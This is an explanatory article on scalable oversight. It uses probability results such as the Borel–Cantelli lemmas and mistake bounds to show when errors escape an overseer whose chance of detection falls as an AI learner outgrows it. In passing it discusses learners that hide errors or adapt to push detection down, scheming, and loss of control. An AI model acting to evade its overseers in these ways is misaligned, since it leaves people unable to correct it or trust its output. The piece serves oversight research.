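# When the chance of catching a learner's errors falls as the learner outgrows its overseer

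## What are the learner, the overseer and the chance of catching an error?

A common way to make an AI system safe is to correct its errors as they are found. A person or program inspects the system's output and reports mistakes, and the developers change the system so that it stops making them. This method can only correct the errors that inspection catches. Researchers in *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, worry that as systems improve, inspection will be less likely to catch each new error than the last.

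Imagine a software company where an AI model writes most of the code and a reviewer reads each change before it goes into the product. Every few months the model's developer releases a better version, which writes more code and makes it more intricate. The reviewer's working day stays the same length. At first she catches most of the mistakes. Two years later she is approving changes that she has only skimmed or hasn't opened.

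*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. Three new frontier models came out in the last eight months of that period. The share of changes that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The volume of changes roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. These figures are evidence of less human inspection but not of more missed errors, because the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. Reversals are a coarse measure, though, since many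 defects never lead to one.

### The correction loop

The *learner* is the system whose errors somebody is trying to correct, here the code-writing model. The *overseer* is whatever does the inspecting: a person, a second model, or a fixed procedure such as a suite of tests. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The learner produces an output.
2. The overseer inspects it, or never gets to it.
3. If the overseer recognises an error, it reports the error, and the report leads to a *correction*, meaning a change to the learner.
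4. If the overseer misses the error, nothing changes, and the learner meets the next task exactly as it was.

A correction in this sense changes the model itself, or its standing instructions, to remove the source of a fault. If the reviewer sends back faulty code and the model only rewrites it, the product is repaired, but the model may produce the same fault next week. Reporting a fault doesn't guarantee even a repair. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every code change inside OpenAI. When it comments on changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, 46% of the comments lead the author to alter the code.

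A *flaw* is a lasting fault in the learner that produces errors repeatedly until a correction removes it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a set of small experiments on AI code review, includes a bug in which a function works out part of a year's insurance premium by dividing by 365, although the convention in that line of business is to use the actual number of days. Suppose a model has picked up the habit of writing the calculation that way. The habit is the flaw. Each faulty premium function the model writes is an *occurrence*, and each occurrence gives the overseer one chance to catch it.

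The *detection probability* of an occurrence is the chance that the overseer both inspects it and recognises it as an error. For occurrence number t the symbol is p_t, and it is a product of two parts:

p_t = (chance of inspecting the output) × (chance of recognising the error, once inspected)

If the reviewer opens 70 of every 100 changes and would spot the 365-day error in half of those she opens, p_t is 0.35. A fall in either rate lowers p_t. The figures from He and colleagues cover only inspection. The company's records can't show how well people recognised errors in the changes they opened.

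The *cumulative detection* is the sum of the detection probabilities so far. If the first four occurrences have chances of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, cumulative detection after four is 0.95. This is the average number of catches to expect if nobody corrected the flaw along the way, so it can rise well above 1 and is not the probability of having caught the flaw. If each occurrence is an independent draw, the chance that all four slipped past is 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 33%. Whether some flaws are never caught depends on whether the sum levels off or keeps growing without limit.

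One reason p_t can fall is a widening *capability gap*, the amount by which the learner's ability at a task exceeds the overseer's. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between two players of unequal strength and gives each an Elo score, as in chess, where the difference between two scores predicts who wins. A player's score at overseeing, or at getting past an overseer, stays low and flat while the player is too weak for the task, then rises with general ability, then levels off. A learner can therefore improve a great deal in general without widening the gap on a task that both sides have already mastered.

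The overseer may also improve along with the learner. Trębacz and colleagues use the same model to write code and to review it, and expect the two abilities to rise together. They also note that finding a fault in a proposed change usually takes less work than writing a correct change. Even so, their reviewer found known bugs more often in human-written code than in code written by Codex.

A learner *converges* if it makes only finitely many mistakes in a run that never ends. A single flaw prevents convergence if nobody ever corrects it and it keeps causing mistakes. Mistakes count whether or not the overseer reports them, and an overseer may have nothing to report for years while the learner keeps dividing by 365.

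### What a mistake bound guarantees

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that answers yes or no to a series of examples and is told after each answer whether it was right. If the right answers all follow a single rule from a known collection, some algorithms are guaranteed to make at most M mistakes, however long the series runs. M is called the *mistake bound*. For example, with 1,024 candidate rules, an algorithm that always gives the answer favored by most of the remaining rules makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules.

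The ceiling on mistakes holds for any rule in the collection and any order of examples, even one that an opponent picks to cause trouble. But it does not limit when the mistakes happen. Littlestone notes that one familiar example could recur any number of times before the learner meets one it cannot yet answer, so a learner with a ceiling of ten mistakes may make its tenth in its millionth trial.

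The limit of ten mistakes holds on the condition that the learner is told about every mistake. It doesn't need to be told when it is right, because the majority algorithm keeps its guarantee even if it revises its list only after mistakes. But an unreported mistake leaves the list unchanged, so the learner can repeat the error without it counting toward the ten. If the overseer misses some mistakes, the limit applies only to the ones it reports.

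### Three ways to miss an error

An overseer can miss errors *by chance, at a steady rate*. A reviewer who checks one in five changes at random, and always recognises the 365-day error when she sees it, has a detection probability of 0.2 on every occurrence. On average she will catch the flaw after five occurrences, and the chance that it goes undetected through fifty is about 1 in 70,000. An overseer whose chance of detection stays the same will eventually catch a flaw that keeps recurring.

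The situation is less reassuring when she catches errors only by chance and that chance keeps falling. She might read one change in five this year, one in ten next year and one in twenty the year after, or she might read as many as ever but understand less of each. She could still catch any given occurrence of the flaw, but the flaw may survive if the chance falls fast enough.

The overseer always misses some other errors because nothing she can observe reveals them. The insurance bug comes close to this. Its division by 365 is wrong only under a convention that a reader cannot infer from the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* planted five bugs of this kind, one per function, and AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of them, depending on how opaque the business domain was. A tax calculation that applied one flat rate instead of brackets, for example, was visible in the arithmetic.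 The test is very small, and a score of zero over a limited number of runs cannot prove that the chance is exactly zero. If it is zero, repeating the review will not help, but telling the reviewer about the convention might.

Sometimes the learner's own action hides its error. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter. The user sees any spam that the filter lets into the inbox and can complain, but usually doesn't look in the spam folder, so the filter gets no report when it sends a genuine message there. Learning under this one-sided feedback is called "apple tasting". With full feedback, as in Littlestone's setting, the best possible limit on the number of mistakes is fixed. With one-sided feedback, the worst-case number of mistakes for some collections of rules grows roughly as the square root of the length of the run. It grows no faster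 because the filter can let some doubtful messages through to find out what they are.

The chance of catching an error, p_t, can fall even when the learner isn't hiding its errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into the safety of their own successors. The paper sets aside *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, and argues that errors would still go unnoticed. One reason is that developers train models towards outputs that human judges approve of, which removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the rest. This is an argument, not a measurement, and it applies mainly to research judgement, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is, and less to code that can be tested. A learner that did hide its errors would also lower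 p_t.

### False alarms

So far we have considered only the errors that an overseer misses. But an overseer can raise its detection probability without understanding the outputs, by flagging more of them. Suppose a judge tosses a coin for each output and reports an error on heads. This judge catches half of all errors, but it also reports half of all correct outputs, and each of those reports is a *false alarm*. The outputs it flags are exactly as likely to be wrong as the ones it passes. A judge who flags every output catches every error but is equally useless.

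The simplest remedy is to subtract the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags from the share of errors that it flags. The result is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect overseer and 0 for one that flips a coin. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how much this subtraction can change an overseer's score. In the study, three AI models reviewed 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much it does before it answers.

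| Judge | Wrong changes flagged | Correct changes flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort | 22% | 6% | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 36% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% | 0.49 |

On catches alone, Opus at high effort barely beats the coin. Its advantage lies almost entirely in the correct changes that it leaves in peace. The two Haiku rows are a warning to anyone who tracks catches over time: extra effort raised the catch rate from 22% to 36%, and false alarms rose by as much, so that the model was flagging more without telling right from wrong any better. (A few garbled verdicts from Haiku at medium effort count as flags here.)

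Filling in such a table requires *ground truth*, the right answer established by a method that does not rely on the overseer's own judgement. Shen and colleagues took theirs mainly from a stricter set of tests, then rechecked every label against written rules and changed eleven. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the task description may not have asked for the behaviour that the failing test checks, so some of the reviewers' misses may have been fair decisions. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the lead author's firm makes a tool that has AI review every code change before it is accepted.

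False alarms also do damage. In the correction loop, a false alarm can lead developers to change a learner that was right. For Littlestone's majority algorithm, a single false report voids the guarantee, because it removes the true rule from the list. False alarms also wear out the people who handle them. Trębacz and colleagues found that users bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and a reviewer that nobody consults has a detection probability of zero. They therefore let their reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer spurious comments. Judged by catch rate alone, the reviewer would have seemed to get worse.

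## When does a falling chance of detection leave errors uncaught for good?

Whether a recurring flaw can go uncaught forever depends on how fast the chance of catching it falls, and a short calculation gives the threshold.

Take the model that divides every annual premium by 365. Let p_t be the reviewer's chance of catching the t-th faulty function, given that she missed all the earlier ones. The chance that the flaw gets past the first n occurrences is then the product of her chances of missing each one:

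(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Each new factor is at most 1, so the product never rises, and it converges to a limit as n grows. That limit is the probability that the flaw is never caught.

### From a product to a sum

Long products are awkward to judge by eye, and the cumulative detection, written s from here on, is easier to work with. Two inequalities connect them. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying these bounds together adds up the exponents, so the probability of escape is at most e^(−s). And if p is no larger than one half, 1 − p is at least 4^(−p). So as long as no single p_t exceeds one half,

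4^(−s) ≤ probability of escape ≤ e^(−s)

If s grows without limit, the upper bound on the probability of escape falls to zero, so the reviewer is sure to catch the flaw eventually. If s levels off, the lower bound stays above zero, so the reviewer may never catch it.

A few chances above one half don't change this. When the sum is finite, only finitely many p_t can be that large, and each multiplies the product by a positive number unless that p_t is exactly 1. If any p_t is 1, the overseer is certain to catch the flaw on that occurrence, which ends it. So if every p_t is below 1, a recurring flaw has a positive chance of escaping forever exactly when the p_t have a finite sum.

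### Two rates of decline

Suppose first that p_t = 1/(t+1), so that the reviewer's chances run 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The flaw gets past n occurrences with probability

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This shrinks to zero, so the reviewer catches the flaw in the end.

Now suppose that p_t = 1/(t+1)², so the chances of detection are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Each factor 1 − 1/(t+1)² splits into t/(t+1) times (t+2)/(t+1). The first parts multiply to 1/(n+1), as before. The second parts are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, and multiply to (n+2)/2. Their product is (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which approaches 1/2 as n grows, so half of all such flaws are never caught. The chances of detection add up to only about 0.645.

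The table sets both beside a reviewer who always has a one-in-five chance.

| Occurrences so far | Still uncaught, p_t = 1/5 | Still uncaught, p_t = 1/(t+1) | Still uncaught, p_t = 1/(t+1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 50.0% |
| No end | 0 | 0 | 50% |

After ten occurrences the middle column looks slightly better than the steady reviewer, because its chances start higher, but its mean wait for a catch is infinite. The mean wait is the sum of the probabilities that the flaw is still there before each occurrence, which here is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and this sum grows without limit. The reviewer catches half of these flaws at the first occurrence, but a few last long enough to make the average infinite. If she has already missed a flaw 1,000 times, she has only an even chance of catching it within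 the next 1,001 occurrences.

The mean wait is very sensitive to the size of the chances. If p_t were 2/(t+2), giving chances of 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, they would fall in much the same way, but the mean wait would be only two occurrences.

In the right-hand column, the reviewer makes nearly all her catches early. If she has missed a flaw ten times, her chance of ever catching it is 1 in 12. After a hundred misses, it is 1 in 102.

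A learner rarely has only one flaw. Suppose it has ten independent flaws, each with a 1/2 chance of never being caught. The overseer eventually catches all ten with probability 1/1,024, so at least one escapes for good with probability 99.9%. On average, five do. The 99.9% figure depends on the flaws being independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect work by AI agents to be more correlated than human work, because the agents share weights, training processes and data. If a single gap in the overseer's knowledge hid all ten flaws, either all of them would escape or none would. The chance that at least one escaped would then be 50%, though the average would still be five.

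### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

In the early twentieth century, Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli stated the standard result in probability theory that links sums of probabilities to events that keep happening. To apply it here, we suppose that the reviewer logs each catch but nobody corrects the flaw, so the log can keep growing.

- **First lemma.** If the probabilities of the catches have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many catches happen. The catches need not be independent.
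- **Second lemma.** If the catches are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then with probability 1 infinitely many catches happen.

The second lemma settles the reassuring case, because a log with infinitely many catches contains at least one, and one catch is enough to correct the error.

When the sum of the p_t is finite, each flaw has a positive chance of escaping for good, but it may still be caught. For example, when p_t = 1/(t+1)², the sum is finite and the reviewer still catches half the flaws. The positive chance of escape follows from the product formula, because the first lemma shows only that the number of catches is finite, and possibly zero. Escape is certain only if every p_t is zero. Bowkis and colleagues describe something close to that when they warn that safety research on much more capable systems may rest on arguments that humans cannot follow, which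 would make its errors impossible to identify.

Whether a flaw is eventually caught depends on the sum of the reviewer's chances of catching it at each occurrence, *given that it is still there*. Suppose that chance is 1/2 every time, and her first catch leads to a correction that ends the flaw. The sum is infinite, and she is certain to catch the flaw eventually. A second mistake is to add up the chances as seen from the start of the run instead. Seen from there, the chance that she catches the flaw at the first occurrence is 1/2, at the second 1/4, at the third 1/8, and so on. These chances shrink only because the flaw has probably gone by then, and they add up to 1 even though she is certain to catch it. Whenever a correction ends the flaw, the chances seen from the start can't add up to more than 1, however good the reviewer is.

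### Learners that change with their history

The second lemma fails without independence. Suppose there is an even chance that the reviewer knows the insurance convention. If she knows it, she catches every occurrence of the flaw, and otherwise she catches none. Before we know which is true, her chance of catching each occurrence is 1/2, so the chances sum to infinity, but half of all such flaws are never caught.

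This kind of dependence is common in real learners and overseers. Developers retrain the model after some errors but not others, and the reviewer learns from what she has seen or gets tired of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, gives an example from SWE-agent, a system that lets a language model edit code. GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap, since they cause more failures in the first place, and the figures concern making errors, not catching them. Still, a list of probabilities fixed in advance would probably describe such a system badly.

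In 1937 the mathematician Paul Lévy removed the need for independence by conditioning on the past. *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains* (Stepanov, 2013) recounts his result, which implies the classical lemmas. Here p_t is the chance of a catch at occurrence t given everything that has happened so far, so the p_t and their sum can differ from one history to another. Lévy showed that, apart from a set of histories with total probability zero, infinitely many catches happen in exactly those histories where the p_t have an infinite sum. The reviewer who may not know the convention is an example. After her first miss, her chance of a catch given the past drops from 1/2 to 0 and stays there, so the sum stops at 1/2 in exactly those runs where the flaw escapes.

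*Localization of reinforced random walks* (2011) gives a short proof of the lemma, which it uses for processes whose next step depends on where they have already been. Applied here, the proof uses a score equal to the number of catches so far minus the sum of the chances so far. Whatever the history, the expected change in this score at the next occurrence is zero, as in a fair bet, which makes the score a *martingale*. When the sum of the chances grows without limit, the score becomes negligible compared with it, so the number of catches also grows without limit.

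If the sum of the p_t would grow without limit for as long as the flaw remained, the overseer catches the flaw with probability 1, however the learner changes in response to what happens. But a learner that adapts to its overseer may be able to push the p_t down far enough that the sum levels off.

No published paper seems to apply Lévy's lemma to an overseer correcting an AI system. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), on a related subject, uses the finite-sum half of the conditional lemma to study agents that learn from experience, but it doesn't study how anyone catches their errors.

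*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match in purpose. In it, a developer tests a system on one task after another to learn when the risk of a new kind of failure is small enough to release it. A cheap automated judge labels most outputs, and the developer audits some of them to establish the ground truth. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of meeting an undiscovered failure shrinks to zero if every failure has at least some fixed chance ρ of being audited. They warn that without this floor, the judge could systematically miss some failures. A fixed floor guarantees an infinite sum, which is enough to ensure that every recurring failure is found, but the 1/(t+1) example shows that this condition is stricter than necessary. Their system stays the same throughout the test, whereas Lévy's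 lemma also covers one that changes.

### One-off errors and fatal errors

The flaws discussed so far recur, so the overseer has repeated chances to catch each one. Other errors happen only once, such as a wrong figure in a single report, and she has one chance to catch each. A reviewer who catches 99 in every 100 will let through about 10,000 of a million such errors. In an endless stream of independent errors, the second lemma implies that she will miss infinitely many, even if her chance of detection holds steady below 1. A falling chance makes the misses more frequent. To miss only finitely many, she would need the chances of a miss, 1 − p_t, to have a finite sum.

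Missing a recurring flaw early often does little lasting harm. Bowkis and colleagues observe that in most fields, later work often exposes mistakes that went unnoticed in an earlier experiment. But some errors leave no chance to try again. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle, and points out that learning by trial and error works only on the assumption that catastrophe is impossible.

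When one miss is fatal, the product formula still applies, with catches and misses swapped. The probability of never missing is p_1 × p_2 × p_3 and so on. If every p_t is above zero, this product stays positive exactly when the chances of a miss, 1 − p_t, have a finite sum. With any constant detection rate below 1, the sum is infinite and the probability of never missing falls to zero. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the arithmetic for a task whose steps must all succeed. At 99% per step, the chance that every step so far has succeeded falls below one half at the 69th step. Engels makes the same point about losing control of a powerful AI system, where repeating a fixed risk makes the chance of keeping control drop exponentially.

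An overseer can improve steadily and still miss a fatal error. If her chance of catching each one rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and on towards certainty, her chances of missing them are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these chances is infinite, so she eventually misses one.

The two demands also differ greatly when the number of occurrences is finite. Suppose there are 1,000 occurrences and the overseer wants a 99% chance of success. She needs a detection probability of about 0.46% per occurrence to catch a recurring flaw at least once, but about 99.999% to catch every one of 1,000 fatal errors.

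In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) applies the stricter condition to an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself. A gate accepts or rejects each proposal, and δ_n is the chance that it accepts the n-th proposal if that proposal is unsafe. Scrivens requires the δ_n to have a finite sum, which leaves a positive probability that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. At one point the paper calls such a system "almost surely safe", which in mathematics means safe with probability 1, but a finite sum does not guarantee that. Concluding from the first lemma that escape is certain would be the same mistake.

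Meeting the condition leads to false alarms, in which the gate rejects good changes. Scrivens also wants the gate to accept infinitely many good changes, which rules out one that rejects everything. The paper proves that a gate cannot meet both requirements if safe and unsafe changes overlap on the measured features it uses to sort proposals, and if the δ_n fall like a power of n steep enough to have a finite sum. As the gate grows stricter about unsafe changes, it must reject so many good ones that the expected number of accepted improvements stays finite. The theorem does not cover some slower schedules that still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n).

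In the finite case, Scrivens calculates that over a million proposals, with the δ_n adding up to 1, the best possible gate of this kind accepts about 87 improvements. A gate that accepts only what it can prove safe would accept about 500,000. The figure of 87 depends on how much overlap the calculation assumes. A total of 1 is also not a cautious limit, because if every proposal were unsafe and the gate's errors were independent, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one getting through.

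Testing also cannot rule out a rare disaster. Li and colleagues concede that if an extremely unlikely failure can do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from unseen failures.

### Runs that end

No learner runs forever, and every sum over a finite run is finite, so the distinction between finite and infinite sums arguably never matters. But each of these results has a version for a run of n occurrences, in which the size of the sum matters instead.

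| Kind of error | Endless run | Run of n occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring flaw | Has a chance of escaping only if the p_t have a finite sum | Escapes with probability at most e^(−s), and at least 4^(−s) if no p_t exceeds 1/2 |
| One-off errors | The overseer misses finitely many if the miss chances have a finite sum | The average number of misses equals the sum of the miss chances |
| Fatal errors | The overseer has a chance of catching them all only if the miss chances have a finite sum | The chance of a fatal miss is at most the sum of the miss chances |

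By the first lemma, the chance of any further catch in the run is at most the sum of the remaining chances of detection. When p_t = 1/(t+1)², that sum is below 1% after a hundred occurrences, so continuing the run would add almost nothing to this reviewer's chance of catching the error.

Lévy's result also has a finite form. The pure mathematics paper *Law of iterated logarithm for inner functions* (2026) proves a version of this form for information arranged in the reverse of the usual time order, and the same argument works forwards. The chance that the cumulative detection reaches s while the overseer has still caught nothing is at most e^(−s), however the p_t depend on the past. This limit is 5% at s = 3 and 1% at s = 4.6. An overseer who could estimate her own p_t honestly would therefore have a running upper limit on the chance of any particular flaw going uncaught up to a given s.

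The critic is right that "in the end" may be too late to matter. Arthan and Oliva (2020) point out in *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* that the classical lemmas link convergence and divergence without giving rates. They supply numerical versions of both lemmas. They also show that the bounds in a direct numerical version of the Kochen–Stone theorem, a generalisation that relaxes independence, cannot in general be computed.

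*CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring the risks of AI systems, converts a bound on the expected delay before detection into a time by which detection is very likely. This conversion doesn't work when p_t = 1/(t+1), because the expected delay is infinite. The product formula still gives such a time, since it shows that the reviewer has a 99% chance of catching the flaw within 99 occurrences.

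Catching a flaw takes much longer when it seldom appears. Suppose that, in the setting Li and colleagues study, a failure appears in 1% of test rounds and only an audit can reveal it. If the developer audits one output in ten, the chance of finding the failure reaches 99% after about 4,600 rounds. If the audit rate instead falls as 1/(t+1), where t is the round number, the audit rates still sum to infinity, so the developer still finds the failure eventually, but reaching 99% takes around 10^200 rounds.

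## How many mistakes does a learner make when fewer and fewer are caught?

Littlestone's mistake bound limits how many corrections a learner needs. If a learner using the majority algorithm starts with 1,024 candidate rules, its overseer will never catch more than ten mistakes, however many she misses.

To see why, we can assume that the learner changes only when the overseer reports a mistake, and that the overseer raises no false alarms. Rounds without a report leave the learner unchanged, so removing them from a run would not affect its answers in the other rounds. The remaining rounds form a series of examples that follow the true rule, and in each one the learner errs and is told so. Littlestone's bound M holds for any such series, so at most M rounds can remain.

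Suppose the overseer catches each mistake with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. On average, the number of catches is p times the number of mistakes. Since there are never more than M catches, the expected number of mistakes is at most M/p. With M = 10, the limit is 20 mistakes for an overseer who catches half of them and 50 for one who catches a fifth. An opponent can push the learner up to this limit by repeating each example the learner gets wrong until the overseer catches the mistake, then moving on to the next.

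*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same identity to a platform that learns from its users' reactions. If users react to a post with probability f, the expected number of reactions is f times the expected number of times the platform shows the post. This holds for any algorithm that chooses the posts, even one that adapts to earlier reactions.

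### When the chance falls with each mistake

Let p_i be the chance of catching the learner's i-th mistake, counting mistakes from all flaws in the order they occur. If the learner keeps making mistakes, the overseer catches, on average, p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n of the first n. The table shows how many mistakes it takes for this sum to reach 10, the most corrections the majority algorithm can need. The last column gives a safer figure, explained below.

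| Chance of catching the i-th mistake | Mistakes until expected catches reach 10 | Mistakes after which the learner has stopped erring, with at least 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20 | 40 |
| 1/√i | 33 | 115 |
| 1/i | about 12,400 | about 270 million |
| 1/i² | never | no such number |

A decline like 1/√i does little harm on this scale. At 1/i the learner still gets its ten corrections, but each one takes about 2.7 times as many mistakes as the one before. An eleventh correction would add two mistakes with the steady reviewer in the first row and about 21,000 with the reviewer in the third row.

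If the chance of catching the i-th mistake is 1/i², the chances add up to only about 1.64. The overseer is certain to catch the first mistake, but half the time she never catches another. The probability that she ever catches ten is below one in five billion. A learner that needs all ten corrections will almost certainly keep making mistakes forever, although M is a worst case and a luckier learner might need only one.

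The figures in the middle column are typical scales and do not limit the average number of mistakes. In general, the cumulative detection, averaged over runs, is at most M when the learner stops making mistakes. With a constant p, cumulative detection is p times the number of mistakes, so a limit on one gives a limit on the other. With a falling p, it is also harder for a run that gets behind schedule to catch up. With p = 1/i, a reviewer who is three catches short after 12,400 mistakes can expect to make them up only once the learner has made about 20 times as many mistakes. Even the wait for her second catch has an infinite mean, like the earlier wait with chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

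The last column avoids this problem by limiting a probability instead of an average. It extends the argument that gave e^(−s) as the limit on a single flaw's chance of escape. When M is 10, the probability that the learner is still making mistakes when cumulative detection reaches 20 is less than 5%, even if the learner changes in response to each report. The limit is loose for a steady reviewer, who will usually finish well before the fortieth mistake.

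All these figures assume that the chance of catching a mistake falls with the number of mistakes. In the software company it may fall with time instead, as each release makes the code harder to review. A flaw that rarely causes mistakes may then cause few or none in the early period, when they are most likely to be caught. Suppose the chance of catching a mistake in round t is 1/t, and a flaw causes mistakes only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances over all rounds have an infinite sum, but in the rounds where the flaw causes mistakes they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and the flaw has a probability of about 29% of never being caught. The learner makes at most 19 mistakes from this flaw in its first million rounds, and its error rate falls towards zero even if it never converges.

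### Buying feedback with a prediction

Some learners can get the feedback they lack by risking extra mistakes. In apple tasting, a learner gets feedback only when it answers yes, which for the spam filter means delivering the message. Suppose that exactly one sender writes genuine messages and the filter starts with no information about which one. With feedback on every message, it could call everything spam until corrected and make only one mistake. With feedback only on delivered messages, the same strategy would lose every genuine message, because the filter would never be corrected.

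A better strategy is to count the messages binned from each sender. When a sender's count reaches √T, where T is the total number of messages in the run, the filter delivers that sender's next message as a test. With 10,000 messages, the filter tests a sender after binning 100 of its messages. It loses at most 100 genuine messages before it finds the right sender and delivers at most 100 spam messages as tests, so it makes at most 200 mistakes. Chase and Mehalel describe a similar rule and trace it to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000.

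The opposite problem, in which every sender except one is genuine, is easy because the filter can deliver everything and identify the spammer from the first complaint. The ordinary mistake bound is 1 for both problems, and *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses an abstract form of them to show that this bound doesn't determine how many mistakes a learner makes with one-sided feedback.

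Helmbold and colleagues also found a general formula, which Raman and colleagues restate. Take an algorithm that, with full feedback, wrongly answers yes at most M₊ times and wrongly answers no at most M₋ times. They showed how to convert it into a randomised learner whose expected number of mistakes with one-sided feedback is at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

The M/p argument gives one way to reach this formula. Suppose the learner answers yes with a small probability q whenever the algorithm would answer no. The learner then discovers each wrong no with probability q, so on average the algorithm produces at most M₋/q of them, and the extra yes answers cause at most qT mistakes. Setting q to √(M₋/T) makes the two bounds equal, at √(T·M₋) each. In the example with one genuine sender, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1, and the formula again gives 200.

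In this scheme the learner chooses its own detection probability, q. For the single genuine sender, q is 1% in a run of 10,000 messages and 0.1% in a run of a million. Although q is lower in the longer run, the expected number of tests rises from 100 to 1,000, so there are more chances to find the error. The filter gets at most 2% of messages wrong in the shorter run and at most 0.2% in the longer one.

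Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule in the collection fits every answer, the worst-case expected number of mistakes either stays constant, grows as √T, or grows in proportion to T, in which case the learner never really learns. With full feedback, √T growth doesn't occur. Chase and Mehalel show that a deterministic learner can learn every collection that a randomized one can, with at most about √(log T) times as many mistakes.

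A learner has still more control if it also chooses the order in which it sees the examples, as a company chooses which applicants to interview first. In this setting, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, find a fourth pattern, in which mistakes grow without limit but no faster than the logarithm of T, the number of examples. For other collections, the learner still makes roughly √T mistakes, or a number proportional to T, even when it chooses the order.

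These guarantees depend on the user recognising spam. A reviewer who doesn't know the insurance convention will miss the 365-day error, and the code-writing model cannot get her to report it by changing its predictions. For the same reason, a learner that asks for help gains nothing if the helper doesn't know the answer.

### Feedback that arrives at random

In another line of research, the learner picks one of several options in each round, suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and sees some of the losses only by chance. No option has to be right every time, so counting mistakes is not enough. The usual measure is *regret*, the learner's expected total loss minus that of the single option that does best over the whole run. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, in which case the average regret per round shrinks to zero. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner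 keeps doing worse than the best option by a fixed amount per round.

*Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) describes the feedback as a random graph. An arrow runs from option A to option B if choosing A may reveal B's loss, and each arrow has its own probability of doing so in any round. The paper's example is a network of environmental sensors. The operator probes one sensor, which may also pass on readings from others, depending on battery levels and the weather. The learner doesn't know the probabilities in advance and must decide which arrows are too unreliable to wait for.

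When the arrows with probability at least ε provide good enough coverage, the best achievable regret is of order √(αT/ε), apart from logarithmic factors. Here α is the size of the largest group of options in which none reveals another. Suppose ε is c/T in a run of T rounds, so that it is smaller in longer runs. The learner can then expect only about c observations through an arrow with probability ε, even if it uses the arrow in every round. The formula becomes T√(α/c), which grows in proportion to T. Esposito and colleagues also prove that, with K options, every algorithm has regret in proportion to T if some option has no incoming arrow with probability above roughly K³/T.

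One option with rare feedback does not have to make the regret bound as large as it would be if every option had rare feedback. Dai and colleagues study the case where each option can reveal only its own loss, and option i does so with probability f_i. They reach a regret of order √(T ln K × Σ1/f_i), summing over the options. Suppose nine options reveal their losses half the time and a tenth does so 1% of the time. The sum is 118, but it would be 1,000 if all ten were treated as having the lowest feedback rate. Since the bound depends on the square root of the sum, it is almost three times smaller. It still grows without limit as any one option's feedback rate approaches zero.

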